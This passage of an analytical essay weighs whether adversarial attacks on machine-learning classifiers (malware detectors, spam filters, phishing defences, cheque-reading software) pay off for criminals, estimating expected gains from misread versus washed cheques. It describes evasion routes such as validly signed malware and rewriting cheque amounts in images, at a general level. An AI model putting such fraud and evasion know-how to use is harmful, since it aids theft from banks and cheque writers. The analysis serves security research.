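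Malware writers have the easiest access to the systems they want to fool, because they can buy an antivirus product and test files on it in private. Spammers can send messages to test accounts, but personalised filters and layered defences like Facebook's make the results less reliable. A cheque thief needs a copy of the target bank's software, and would probably need help from an insider or a supplier to get it.

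The fourth premise separates phishing from malware and cheque fraud. Once a phishing message reaches the inbox, the main remaining defence is often its reader, and people in the study by Yuan and colleagues missed about half of ordinary phishing pages. Malware that evades a detector must also avoid behaviour monitoring and, in some organisations, analysts. A cheque has to get past the comparison of the two amounts written on it, any clerk who looks at it, and the person who wrote it.

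Spammers routinely try to evade filters, and simple methods usually cost them less than mathematical ones. Malware authors also have alternatives to mathematical attacks. The most widespread sample in Unit 42's study posed as a recipe application and carried a valid digital signature, so static detection initially treated it as legitimate. Obtaining that signature under a company's name required no knowledge of the classifier. The sample appeared at more than 50 organisations, where Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, blocked it with the help of behaviour monitoring and cloud analysis.

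### A misread cheque against a washed one

A rough calculation shows what a cheque thief would gain. Let $r$ be the share of cheques on which the attack works, $k$ the chance that the thief keeps the money, and $D$ the difference between the misread sum and the true one. For a washed cheque, let $V$ be the sum the thief collects and $k_w$ the chance of keeping it. The expected gains per cheque are

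$$G_{\text{misread}} = r\,k\,D, \qquad G_{\text{washed}} = k_w\,V.$$

Banks stopped 91% of attempted cheque fraud by value in 2018, which suggests a $k_w$ of about 0.09. At that rate, washing an average US cheque of \$2,653 would bring an expected gain of about \$239. This estimate is probably low for a thief who also writes in a larger amount.

In a published example, software misread a \$401 cheque as \$701, a difference of \$300. With $r$ at 0.17, the expected gain is \$51 even if the thief always keeps the money, and less than \$5 if banks stop 91% of these attempts too.

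The expected gain is higher with larger cheques. If the software read \$4,010 as \$7,010 and the thief always kept the money, the expected gain would be about \$510. To match the expected gain from the washed cheque, the thief would have to keep the money 47% of the time. Keeping it that often seems unlikely, because the bank has the true amount and the payee's account on record. A thief who withdrew the money and disappeared would need another identity and account for the next cheque.

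The calculation also leaves out what each method requires. Washing a cheque requires stolen mail, chemicals and an account in a suitable name. Causing a misreading requires a copy of the bank's software, about 10,000 queries per cheque and a way to submit an altered image. It also requires a supply of genuine cheques made out to the thief, since the attack works on only about one in six. An AI agent could run the queries but not supply the cheques or the accounts.

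A thief who can submit an altered image of a cheque would do better to rewrite both amounts in it than to use an adversarial attack. Gjomemo and colleagues did this in about ten minutes per cheque, without any queries to the cheque reader.

Attacks on cheque readers could become more worthwhile for thieves if someone found a mark that raised the amount on many different cheques, much as one piece of text hid many different malicious programs from Cylance's product. A thief would then need only one search, and could sell the mark to others. Balkanski and colleagues searched separately for each cheque, and nobody has demonstrated a reusable mark.
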